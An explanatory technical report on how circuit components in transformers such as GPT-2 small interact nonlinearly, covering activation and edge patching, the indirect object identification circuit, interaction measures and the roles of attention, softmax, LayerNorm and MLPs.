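# Nonlinear dependencies between circuit components in transformers and the attribution of behaviour to single edges

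## Circuits, edges and how an edge is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Much of their work involves looking for *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that account for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They find circuits by changing an internal value at one place, measuring how much the output changes, and keeping the places where it changes a lot. This works well if each connection contributes separately, but in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the effect of one connection often depends on others. Some components matter only together, and some do almost nothing until another component is removed. Testing one place at a time can then give a badly wrong estimate of how much that place matters.

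Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use it because it contains the circuit they have studied most, the one for indirect object identification.

### The model as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, the next token. In a transformer, each position has a vector called the *residual stream*, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which attention heads and MLP layers update. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that set how much of each position's value vector it copies to the current position. An MLP layer, a small feed-forward network,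 transforms the vector at each position separately.

Neither kind overwrites the stream. Each computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, a description that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The input of any component *v* is therefore a plain sum:

x_v = Σ z_u, over every component *u* that comes before *v*

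Here z_u is the output of *u*, and the token embedding counts as the first *u*. A head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of the sum. So the model is a graph in which every component has an edge to every later one.

The layout of a model determines its number of edges. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP. There are 66 ways to pick an earlier and a later layer and 144 ways to pick a head from each, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads where one can feed the other. A head has separate query, key and value inputs, so researchers usually count three edges per pair, or 28,512. Adding the edges that start at the embedding or an MLP, or end at an MLP or the output, gives 32,491, the total reported in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

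All these edges exist on every prompt, but most of them make no difference to any particular behaviour. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) computes from the weights alone how well the directions each component writes line up with the directions each later component reads. This shows which channels are possible given the weights, but finding out which ones a behaviour uses requires running the model and intervening on it.

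### Clean and corrupted prompts

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to name the person who receives the object, who in this example is the one whose name has appeared only once.

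Researchers measure the behaviour by subtracting the model's raw score (its *logit*) for "John" from its logit for "Mary". This logit difference is positive when the model gives the right name the higher score. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and the difference was positive for 99.3% of them.

A *clean* prompt elicits the behaviour, and its *corrupted* counterpart has the same form but lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. For IOI, the usual corruption replaces the names with three unrelated ones so that no name occurs twice, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Hanna and colleagues instead changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes John and Mary about equally likely completions.

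The choice of prompts matters because an experiment that swaps values between two prompts can detect only what differs between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several corruptions of one IOI sentence. If the names swap positions but keep their roles, the test detects components that track the positions of the names. If one name is replaced so that no name repeats, it detects components that deal with repetition. Neither test will detect a head that handles English grammar in general.

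### One edge, step by step

Activation patching means replacing a value in one run of the model with the value from another run. *Node* patching replaces a component's output for every later component, while *edge* patching replaces it for only one, and the others receive the original.

One example is the test of the edge from head 8.6 to the query input of head 9.9, two heads in the IOI circuit. The first number in each label is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

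1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 8.6. Call it z′.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save the output of the same head, z, and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the run gets to head 9.9, compute its query from x + (z′ − z) instead of from the stream x. Its key and value inputs still get x, and so does everything else in the model.
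4. Let head 9.9 finish with the altered query and add its output to the stream, and let every later component compute from the result as usual.
5. Note the new logit difference. The fall from the old one to the new one is the score of the edge on this pair of prompts.
6. Repeat for many pairs and take the average.

Step 3 is simple because the stream is a sum, so changing one term changes the total by the same amount. Step 4 will cause a problem later because the change can also affect the outputs of components after head 9.9, and the edge's score includes those effects.

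Automatic methods commonly add up an edge's effects over all token positions, so effects of opposite sign cancel. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by estimated effect, with and without this cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, whereas lists made with the same method on different data differed in 3.9%.

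Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with *path patching*, which differs slightly from the edge patch above because the direct path from one head to another includes any route through the MLPs in between. They run the clean prompt with the sending head corrupted and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and record the input that reaches the receiving head. In a final run, they give the receiving head that input and recompute everything after it. The method extends to whole chains from input to output, but testing them all takes a lot of computation because the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

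### Noising, denoising and what to put in the gap

The steps above are an example of *noising*, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. In *denoising*, we run the corrupted prompt, feed head 9.9 the clean output of head 8.6, and measure how much of the preference for Mary returns. Heimersheim and Nanda say noising tests whether a value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two are not symmetric, and an edge can score high on one and near zero on the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default.

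Noising is also a form of *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution and putting something else in its place. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts, so they averaged over the three-name prompts. An average over IOI prompts would still have contained the information that some name occurs twice. A third option, resample ablation, takes the value from one other prompt, and is the same as noising when that prompt is the corrupted one. Some earlier work added random noise to the token embeddings, but the outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise.

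Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value used in an ablation partly defines the task. An IOI circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the components that determine that the next token should be a name, while one tested with mean ablation can omit them because the average activations already contain their result.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that feed into those, and so on back towards the input. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

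| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" | first "John" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | token after first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | queries of name movers |
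| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" | logits, with opposite sign |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | names, differing by head | logits |

In the example sentence, the token after the first "John" is "went", and the previous-token heads record there that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match the name against that record and attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads instead attend directly to the first "John". Both groups then write, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before and where.

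The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and into the queries of the name movers, where it shifts attention away from both Johns. The name movers therefore attend mostly to Mary, giving her 0.59 of their attention on average, and raise the logit of the name they attend to. The negative name movers work the same way but lower that logit, which reduces the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers contribute little in the intact model. The researchers discovered them only after removing all three name movers at once and finding that the model performed almost as well as before.

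The MLPs are missing from this picture. The study left them alone, apart from some knockout experiments.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To check a circuit C, an experimenter compares F(M), the full model's average logit difference, with F(C), the average after ablating everything outside C. The circuit is *faithful* if the two are close. For the 26 heads, they differ by 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's average of 3.56.

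If the circuit is a set of edges, ablation is applied to individual edges. In the version by Hanna and colleagues, each component's input is again a sum over earlier components. The sum uses the current output z_u if the edge from *u* is in the circuit and the corrupted output z′_u if it isn't. They then rescale the resulting score so that 0 is the full model's score on corrupted prompts and 1 is its score on clean ones.

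The 87% score depends on ablating nodes rather than edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score went well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open research models. Keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, and not just the selected ones, can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

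Faithfulness also has a blind spot. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit and half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added *completeness*: for every set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, so that circuit and model respond alike to further damage. In the example, let K be the sub-circuit the researcher found. Without it the circuit has nothing left, while the model still has its spare.

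A reduced IOI circuit with no backup or negative heads comes within about 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit does. But when a whole class of heads is removed from both the model and the reduced circuit, the model does much better. The 26-head circuit passes this test but fails a harder one, in which a greedy search chooses the set of removed heads, K, to make the gap between model and circuit as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09 for the worst sets found. Checking every K is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

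### Ranking and adding

Researchers usually build circuits with a less demanding method: they score each edge in the otherwise intact model, rank the edges by the size of their scores, and keep the top ones. Even this is slow with 32,491 edges, so many use gradients to estimate all the scores at once, but these are still estimates of single-edge effects. Hanna and colleagues themselves warn that scoring edges independently may be less accurate than removing them one after another.

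Scoring edges this way assumes that an edge with a small score in the intact model matters little to the behaviour, and that the effect of removing a group of edges is roughly the sum of their separate scores. Both assumptions also apply to whole components, where the evidence is clearest.

Effects are sometimes close to additive. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues altered the two signals separately and together, and a sum of two effects predicted the logit difference with a mean error of 7% of the normal value.

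In the same study, removing any single MLP after the first one does little harm, but removing all of them takes the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one. Anyone who ranked these MLPs by their separate scores would have wrongly discarded them all.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, replaced the outputs of chosen heads in GPT-2 small with those from a different IOI prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. No single head or pair was enough to change the answer, but a set of three was. The heads' effects could still be additive, since three modest contributions could together cross a threshold. But the result does mean that any head found on its own would have been an incomplete explanation of the behaviour.

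The clearest example of effects that don't add comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who noised heads in groups. Corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added, corrupting all 144 together would lower it by 6.19. The measured loss was 3.68, less than for the circuit heads alone. When the circuit heads are corrupted, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well restores 1.08 of the logit difference.

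## What it means for two components to interact

In the last example, corrupting two groups of heads together lowered the logit difference by less than the two separate losses add up to. That gap is the groups' *interaction*. Write D(A) for the drop in the metric after removing component A alone, and D(A, B) for the drop after removing both A and B. Then

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

If we count the 26 circuit heads as one component and the other 118 as a second, their interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51.

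The interaction also measures how much B's importance changes when A is removed. D(A, B) − D(A) is the damage done by removing B from a model that has already lost A, and the interaction is that damage minus the damage done by removing B from the intact model. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so the interaction is also the change in A's importance when B is removed. A positive interaction means each component matters more without the other, and a negative one means each matters less.

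### Four cases with two inputs

Suppose A and B can each be on (1) or off (0), both start on, and removing one means switching it off.

| Case | Output with both on | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

In the additive case, a researcher who tests one component at a time correctly finds that each contributes 1 of the 2. In the AND case, removing either component reduces the output to zero, so the researcher credits each with the whole effect, and the credits sum to twice the total effect. The researcher still includes both components in the circuit and only overestimates the size of their effects.

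OR is worse for anyone building a circuit. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output, so the researcher discards both and ends up with a circuit that can't produce the output at all. With XOR, the output is 1 when exactly one component is on. Removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so both seem to suppress it. Removing both leaves the output at 0, although the researcher would expect 2 from adding the separate effects.

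Real circuits contain connections close to the first three types, but measured interactions rarely fit one exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the metric by 0.374 and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction was +0.216, so each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. For the MLPs in layers 0 and 1, the interaction was −0.286. We would expect a negative value if the later MLP works on the output of the earlier one, because removing the earlier MLP already takes away part of the later one's input.

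A positive interaction doesn't always mean redundancy, as the XOR case shows. In the IOI circuit, removing the negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 has also been removed. The interaction is +0.63, but the two heads are not substitutes. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference less without head 8.6 because it depends on 8.6's output.

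Terminology in this field is also inconsistent. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use "synergy" for what this report calls a negative interaction and "redundancy" for a positive one. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on biological data, uses the two words the other way round, so "redundancy" means that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

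### Three components and more

With three components, the single drops and the pairwise interactions may still not add up to the joint drop. Whatever is left over is a three-way interaction:

D(A, B, C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

The same step works for any number. Define the interaction of a set as its joint drop minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets, where a single component's term is just its own drop. The joint drop of a set S is then, by construction, the sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of S. This is the *Möbius expansion*. To compute one term directly from measured drops, use

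I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R), over every subset R of T

where |T| is the number of components in T. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply the expansion to the model's full vector of logits, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove it for noising. Game theorists have had a version since 1963, when John Harsanyi used it to divide the winnings of a coalition among its subgroups. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) applies his terms to the inputs of neural networks.

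Measuring every pair can miss an interaction among three components. Suppose three components are on and any one of them suffices. Removing one or two of them does nothing and removing all three causes a drop of 1, so every single-component drop and every pairwise interaction is zero. The entire effect is in the three-way term, which is +1. If all three components are necessary, every removal causes a drop of 1, each pairwise interaction is −1, and the three-way term is again 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The sign of the interaction therefore distinguishes AND from OR for two components but not for three.

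The single-cell study measured the effects of removing pairs and some triples of internal features from the same biological pathway. On average, the effect of removing a pair was 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects, and the effect of removing a triple was 0.59 times the sum. If all single effects were equal and only pairs interacted, the figure for triples would be 0.48, so the three-way terms seem to be substantial there.

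Even the interaction of a single pair depends on which other components are present, so one measurement in the intact model can't show how it varies. Aghilar and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with every combination of ten IOI circuit heads ablated, and computed the interaction of each pair against every combination of the other eight. For pairs of name movers, the most negative value was −0.27 on average and the most positive was +0.17.

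### Why nobody lists all the terms

Ten heads have a manageable 1,024 subsets. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small have about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion triples, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. At a thousand patched runs per second, testing every pair of edges on one pair of prompts would take six days, and testing every triple would take about 180 years.

Measurement error also makes terms for many components hard to estimate. A term for k components adds and subtracts 2^k measurements, so the true values largely cancel while the errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and of equal size, a ten-way term has about 32 times the error of one measurement. *SPEX* (2025) avoids estimating Möbius terms directly, partly because doing so amplifies noise. Its method assumes that only a few interactions are large and searches for those, using a different expansion in which small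 errors stay small. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that this method works for up to about 1,000 input features, whereas an earlier framework for interaction scores was practical only up to about 20. Even a small language model has far more than 1,000 edges.

### The Redwood decomposition

A drop also depends on what replaces the removed component. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023), from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, defines interaction for cases where the replacement comes from randomly chosen prompts. A companion post by MacLeod and colleagues explains the idea with the function f(x, y) = xy.

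Let x₀ and y₀ be the two inputs on the prompt of interest, let X and Y be their values on a random prompt, and write E for an average over random prompts. The output x₀y₀ is then the sum of four parts:

- E[XY], the average output;
- (x₀ − E[X]) · E[Y], the contribution of x₀ when y is average;
- (y₀ − E[Y]) · E[X], the contribution of y₀ when x is average;
- (x₀ − E[X])(y₀ − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y), which is whatever the first three leave unexplained.

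The last part, the interaction, is called the *Wick product*. The covariance, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], measures how much X and Y tend to be high together. So the Wick product shows whether x₀ and y₀ go together more than X and Y usually do.

Take x₀ = y₀ = 1, and let X and Y be independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. Each of the four parts is then 1/4. If X and Y are instead always equal on the random prompts, the average output rises to 1/2, the two single contributions stay at 1/4 each, and the interaction falls to zero. The function and the inputs are the same in both cases, so these changes come only from the choice of random prompts.

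If the replacement values are fixed at zero, the first three parts vanish and the interaction is the whole output, 1. This is the AND case from the table, where the interaction was −1. The signs differ because MacLeod and colleagues split up the output, while the definition used here splits up the drop.

The same recipe works for a real model, with measured averages in place of the products. The Wick term always averages to zero over the comparison prompts, so MacLeod and colleagues use a second quantity, the *generalized covariance*, to describe interaction on average. It is the average output when both components take their values from the same random prompt, minus the average output when they take them from two different prompts. For f(x, y) = xy, this is the ordinary covariance. With more inputs it becomes the *generalized cumulant decomposition*, which has one term for each way of dividing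 the inputs into groups. There are 5 terms for three inputs and 115,975 for ten, so listing them all is even less practical than for the Möbius expansion.

### A cheap check and its blind spot

As an alternative to computing all this, MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a group of components together and comparing the drop with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. If the two differ, some components in the group interact, but the check doesn't show which ones.

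Wang made a similar comparison with larger parts. In each of several models, he split a cluster of closely connected heads into the five that most clearly perform induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and the rest. In four models, the effects of ablating each part separately added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole cluster, which is a negative interaction.

If the drops from removing each component alone add up to the drop from removing them all together, there may be no interactions, or the interactions may cancel. Suppose the output is (A OR B) + (C AND D), with all four components initially active. Removing A, B, C or D alone lowers the output by 0, 0, 1 and 1 respectively, and removing all four lowers it by 2. The totals match even though both pairs interact, and a researcher who relied on this check would discard A and B. Testing A and B as a separate group would reveal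 their interaction, but the researcher would first have to suspect it.

This kind of cancellation is plausible in real circuits. Head 8.6 has an interaction of +0.63 with the negative name mover 10.7, as described above, and an interaction of −0.50 with induction head 5.5. These two terms nearly offset each other in any group that contains all three heads.

The choice of group matters too. Gong and colleagues ran the comparison on IOI with groups of different sizes:

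| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The name movers and the backups are each close to additive when tested separately, so nearly all of the interaction is between the two groups. A random set of heads of the same size was approximately additive, so the large departure from additivity is specific to these heads.

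### Two small changes to the same input

For two edges that enter the same component, there is a formula that shows what an interaction depends on. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive it to motivate a method that learns to score edges. Let u be the component's clean input at one token position, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes that patching the two edges makes to it. Write L(v) for the metric we get by setting this input to v and letting the rest of the model run. Because the input is a sum, patching both edges changes it to u + d₁ + d₂. The quantity to compute is the mixed difference

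L(u + d₁ + d₂) − L(u + d₁) − L(u + d₂) + L(u)

For a small change d, L(u + d) is approximately L(u) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd. Here g is the gradient of L at u, and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. When we substitute this into the mixed difference, the constants cancel, and so do the gradient terms, since g·(d₁ + d₂) = g·d₁ + g·d₂. The d₁ᵀHd₁ and d₂ᵀHd₂ terms also cancel, leaving d₁ᵀHd₂, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the size of the changes.

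Tan and colleagues define an effect as the patched metric minus the clean one, which is the reverse of a drop. In the convention used here,

I ≈ −d₁ᵀHd₂

The AND case confirms the sign. AND can be written as xy, whose mixed second derivative is 1. Switching both inputs off changes each by −1, so the interaction is −(−1)(1)(−1) = −1, as in the table. OR can be written as x + y − xy, whose mixed second derivative is −1, so its interaction is +1.

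If everything from this input to the metric is linear, H is zero and the two edges don't interact. Where there is curvature, it must link the two directions d₁ and d₂ for the edges to interact. For example, the interaction is zero if each change passes through its own nonlinear function and the results are added.

The metric counts as part of the downstream map, so it can introduce an interaction. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4, to which two components contribute 2 each, with no interaction. The probability of the right name against the wrong one is then 0.98. Removing either component alone lowers it to 0.88, and removing both lowers it to 0.50. On this metric the interaction is +0.28, so two additive components look partly redundant. One advantage of the logit difference is that it avoids this effect.

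The formula is accurate only for small changes. Tan and colleagues also give an exact version for changes of any size, which replaces H with its average over all the inputs u + s·d₁ + r·d₂, where s and r run from 0 to 1. Both versions need a smooth function, so they don't apply directly at the kink of a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) or to a metric that records only the top answer. The definition by drops has no such limits. Surveying all pairs still takes a lot of computation, even with the formula. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that measuring the second-order terms between n components takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products, each requiring about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

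The formula also doesn't cover edges that follow one another. Suppose one edge runs from A to B, another runs from B to C, and the first affects the output only through the second. Patching the second edge overwrites whatever the first one contributed, so patching both produces the same drop as patching the second alone. The interaction then equals minus the drop from patching the first edge alone, even in a fully linear model.

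## How attention and normalization make one head's effect depend on another's

By the formula at the end of the previous section, two edges into the same input interact only if the metric depends nonlinearly on that input. The nonlinearity comes from how components read the residual stream, since they write to it only by addition. A transformer like GPT-2 small has five sources of nonlinearity: the product of queries and keys, the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, LayerNorm, and the activation function of the MLPs.

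### Queries and keys

To work out how much to attend from position q to position k, a head first computes a score. Let x_q and x_k be the normalized streams at the two positions, and let W_Q and W_K be the head's query and key matrices. The score is

s = x_qᵀ M x_k, with M = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √64

where 64 is the length of GPT-2 small's query and key vectors (the formula omits bias terms). The score is linear in x_q if x_k stays fixed, and the other way round, but it isn't linear in the two together.

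Suppose one earlier head adds a vector a at the query position and another adds b at the key position. Write q₀ and k₀ for everything else in the two streams. Then

s = q₀ᵀMk₀ + aᵀMk₀ + q₀ᵀMb + aᵀMb

Removing either head deletes the last term, aᵀMb, and removing both deletes it only once, so the interaction on the score is exactly −aᵀMb. If aᵀMb makes up most of the score, the two heads form an AND.

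*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a case in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had taken information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written it at that "a". The largest contribution to the attention score came from Ivory Coast on the query side combined with Zambia on the key side. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. What the earlier head wrote therefore seems to matter a lot for some queries and very little for others. The researchers didn't ablate the earlier head, so they didn't measure an interaction between the two heads.

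If two heads both write to the query, or both write to the key, their contributions to the attention score add up, at least before the softmax.

### The softmax

The softmax turns the scores at one query position into weights that sum to 1:

w_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Only differences between scores matter. A component that raises every score by the same amount has no effect on attention.

Suppose a head can attend to two positions. Two upstream heads each add 4 to the first position's score, and the second position's score is 0. The first position gets an attention weight of 0.9997 with both upstream heads, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing either head alone lowers the weight by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.50, so the interaction is about +0.46. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. But once one head is gone, removing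 the other lowers the weight by 0.48, about 27 times as much as when both were present.

The result depends on the competitor. Here are the same two heads with three different competing scores:

| Competing score | Weight with both heads | With one | With neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.5 | +0.46 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | −0.46 |

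The two upstream heads do the same thing in every row, but they are redundant in the top row, additive in the middle row and jointly necessary in the bottom row. How they interact depends on the competing score, which other components set. This is one way that three-way terms arise in the Möbius expansion.

The slope of the curve explains the pattern. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own score as w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.0003 at a weight of 0.9997. The small slope near a weight of 1 is also why gradients from the intact model can miss heads like these.

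### Attention weights and values

The attention weights then multiply the value vectors. This is another product in which both factors depend on earlier components, the weights through the queries and keys and the value vectors through the value inputs.

Suppose a head attends to a position with weight 0.9, and the value there would add 2 units of logit difference at full weight, so the head's output is 1.8. Removing a component that steers attention lowers the weight to 0.1 and the output to 0.2, a drop of 1.6. Removing the component that supplied the value causes a drop of 1.8, and so does removing both. The interaction, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, is −1.6, because the attention weight has no effect on the output once the value is gone.

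In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues found them by path-patching each earlier head into the name movers' queries. They focused on queries because the name movers' value matrices seemed to just copy tokens, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much information about the task. Patching each of the four S-inhibition heads clearly reduced the logit difference, and patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first John.

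Across prompts, the attention weight a name mover gave a name correlated above 0.81 with how strongly it wrote that name. On this path, the S-inhibition heads therefore affect the answer only by changing the attention weights that multiply the names, so this effect disappears without the name movers.

Their signals about the name and the position of the first John still combined almost additively, as described earlier. The softmax may partly explain this. The name movers' average weight on Mary is 0.59, where the softmax curve is nearly straight and its slope, w(1 − w), is 0.24, close to its maximum. But on some prompts a name mover could be much closer to saturation.

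Two methods that trace contributions on a single run, without patching, also find this connection. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) ranked the heads that feed each name mover on 100 IOI prompts. S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 on the query side, where they appeared every time, and 10 on the key side, where they appeared 48% of the time.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that nearly every upstream head writes something into the directions a later head uses for its queries and keys. When they measured whole contributions to the scores of name movers 9.9 and 10.0, many unrelated heads looked important. Head 8.6 stood out only after they kept the few directions that accounted for the score and dropped the rest, which roughly cancelled.

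They also tested edges in groups. Interventions were often additive when the edges were parallel, but often not when they were sequential. The second result fits the earlier point that sequential edges can interact even in a linear model.

### LayerNorm and MLPs

Before each attention layer, each MLP and the final logits, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then applies a fixed scale and shift. Every component that has written to the stream affects the divisor, including those that wrote in unrelated directions.

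If A writes 3 in the direction the next component reads and B writes 4 at a right angle to it, then, ignoring the mean and the constants, the stream has length 5 and the next component receives 3/5 = 0.6. Without B, the stream has length 3 and the component receives 3/3 = 1. Removing B therefore raises the reading by 0.4, even though B wrote nothing in that direction. Removing A lowers the reading by 0.6 if B is present and by 1 if it isn't, so the interaction is +0.4.

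Having only two components exaggerates the effect. In a real residual stream, many components contribute to the vector's length, so removing one usually changes it only slightly. When Franco and Crovella removed the signal on a single edge, the length typically changed by less than 1%. The effect is larger when an ablation removes a large output or many outputs. The final LayerNorm is also a source of self-repair.

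LayerNorm also affects how much an early head's output contributes to later layers. In several model families, including GPT-2, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. Because LayerNorm rescales the stream, the early head's output makes up a shrinking share of later components' input unless something in between amplifies it. The head's effect on a late layer can therefore depend on the components that amplify its output.

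Each unit in an MLP adds up its inputs and applies an activation function. Suppose the function is a ReLU, the unit has a bias of −1.5, and A and B each add 1. The output is then 0.5 with both inputs and 0 with one or neither. Removing A, B or both lowers the output by 0.5, so the interaction is −0.5. If the unit's output lowers the logit difference, the signs flip and the interaction is +0.5. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, which makes the threshold more gradual but is still nonlinear.

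### Freezing the nonlinear parts

These dependencies arise in a few identifiable operations, so one remedy is to hold those operations' values fixed. Elhage and colleagues divided each head into a QK circuit, which computes the attention pattern, and an OV circuit, which determines what the head copies. The OV circuit is linear for any fixed pattern.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use this idea in Anthropic's *attribution graphs*. The nodes are mostly *features*, learned units that are active on relatively few tokens and often correspond to a recognizable concept. To get them, they train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that reproduces the outputs of the MLPs using such features. They then build a graph for one prompt as follows:

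1. Run the model and record its attention patterns and the divisors used in normalization.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, and add a constant for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The model's output is now exactly what it was before.
3. Treat the recorded patterns and divisors as constants, and compute the derivative w of each feature's input with respect to each earlier feature.
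4. Multiply w by the activation of the earlier feature to get the weight of the edge between them.

The features' thresholds are then the only remaining nonlinearity, and the input to each feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Two edges into the same feature don't interact in their effect on that input, so a researcher can consider them in any order. Computing the edge weights also requires no corrupted prompt or patched runs.

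As a result, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that leads the model to attend there. Similarly, a graph of the IOI prompt could connect "Mary" to the answer but would leave out the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

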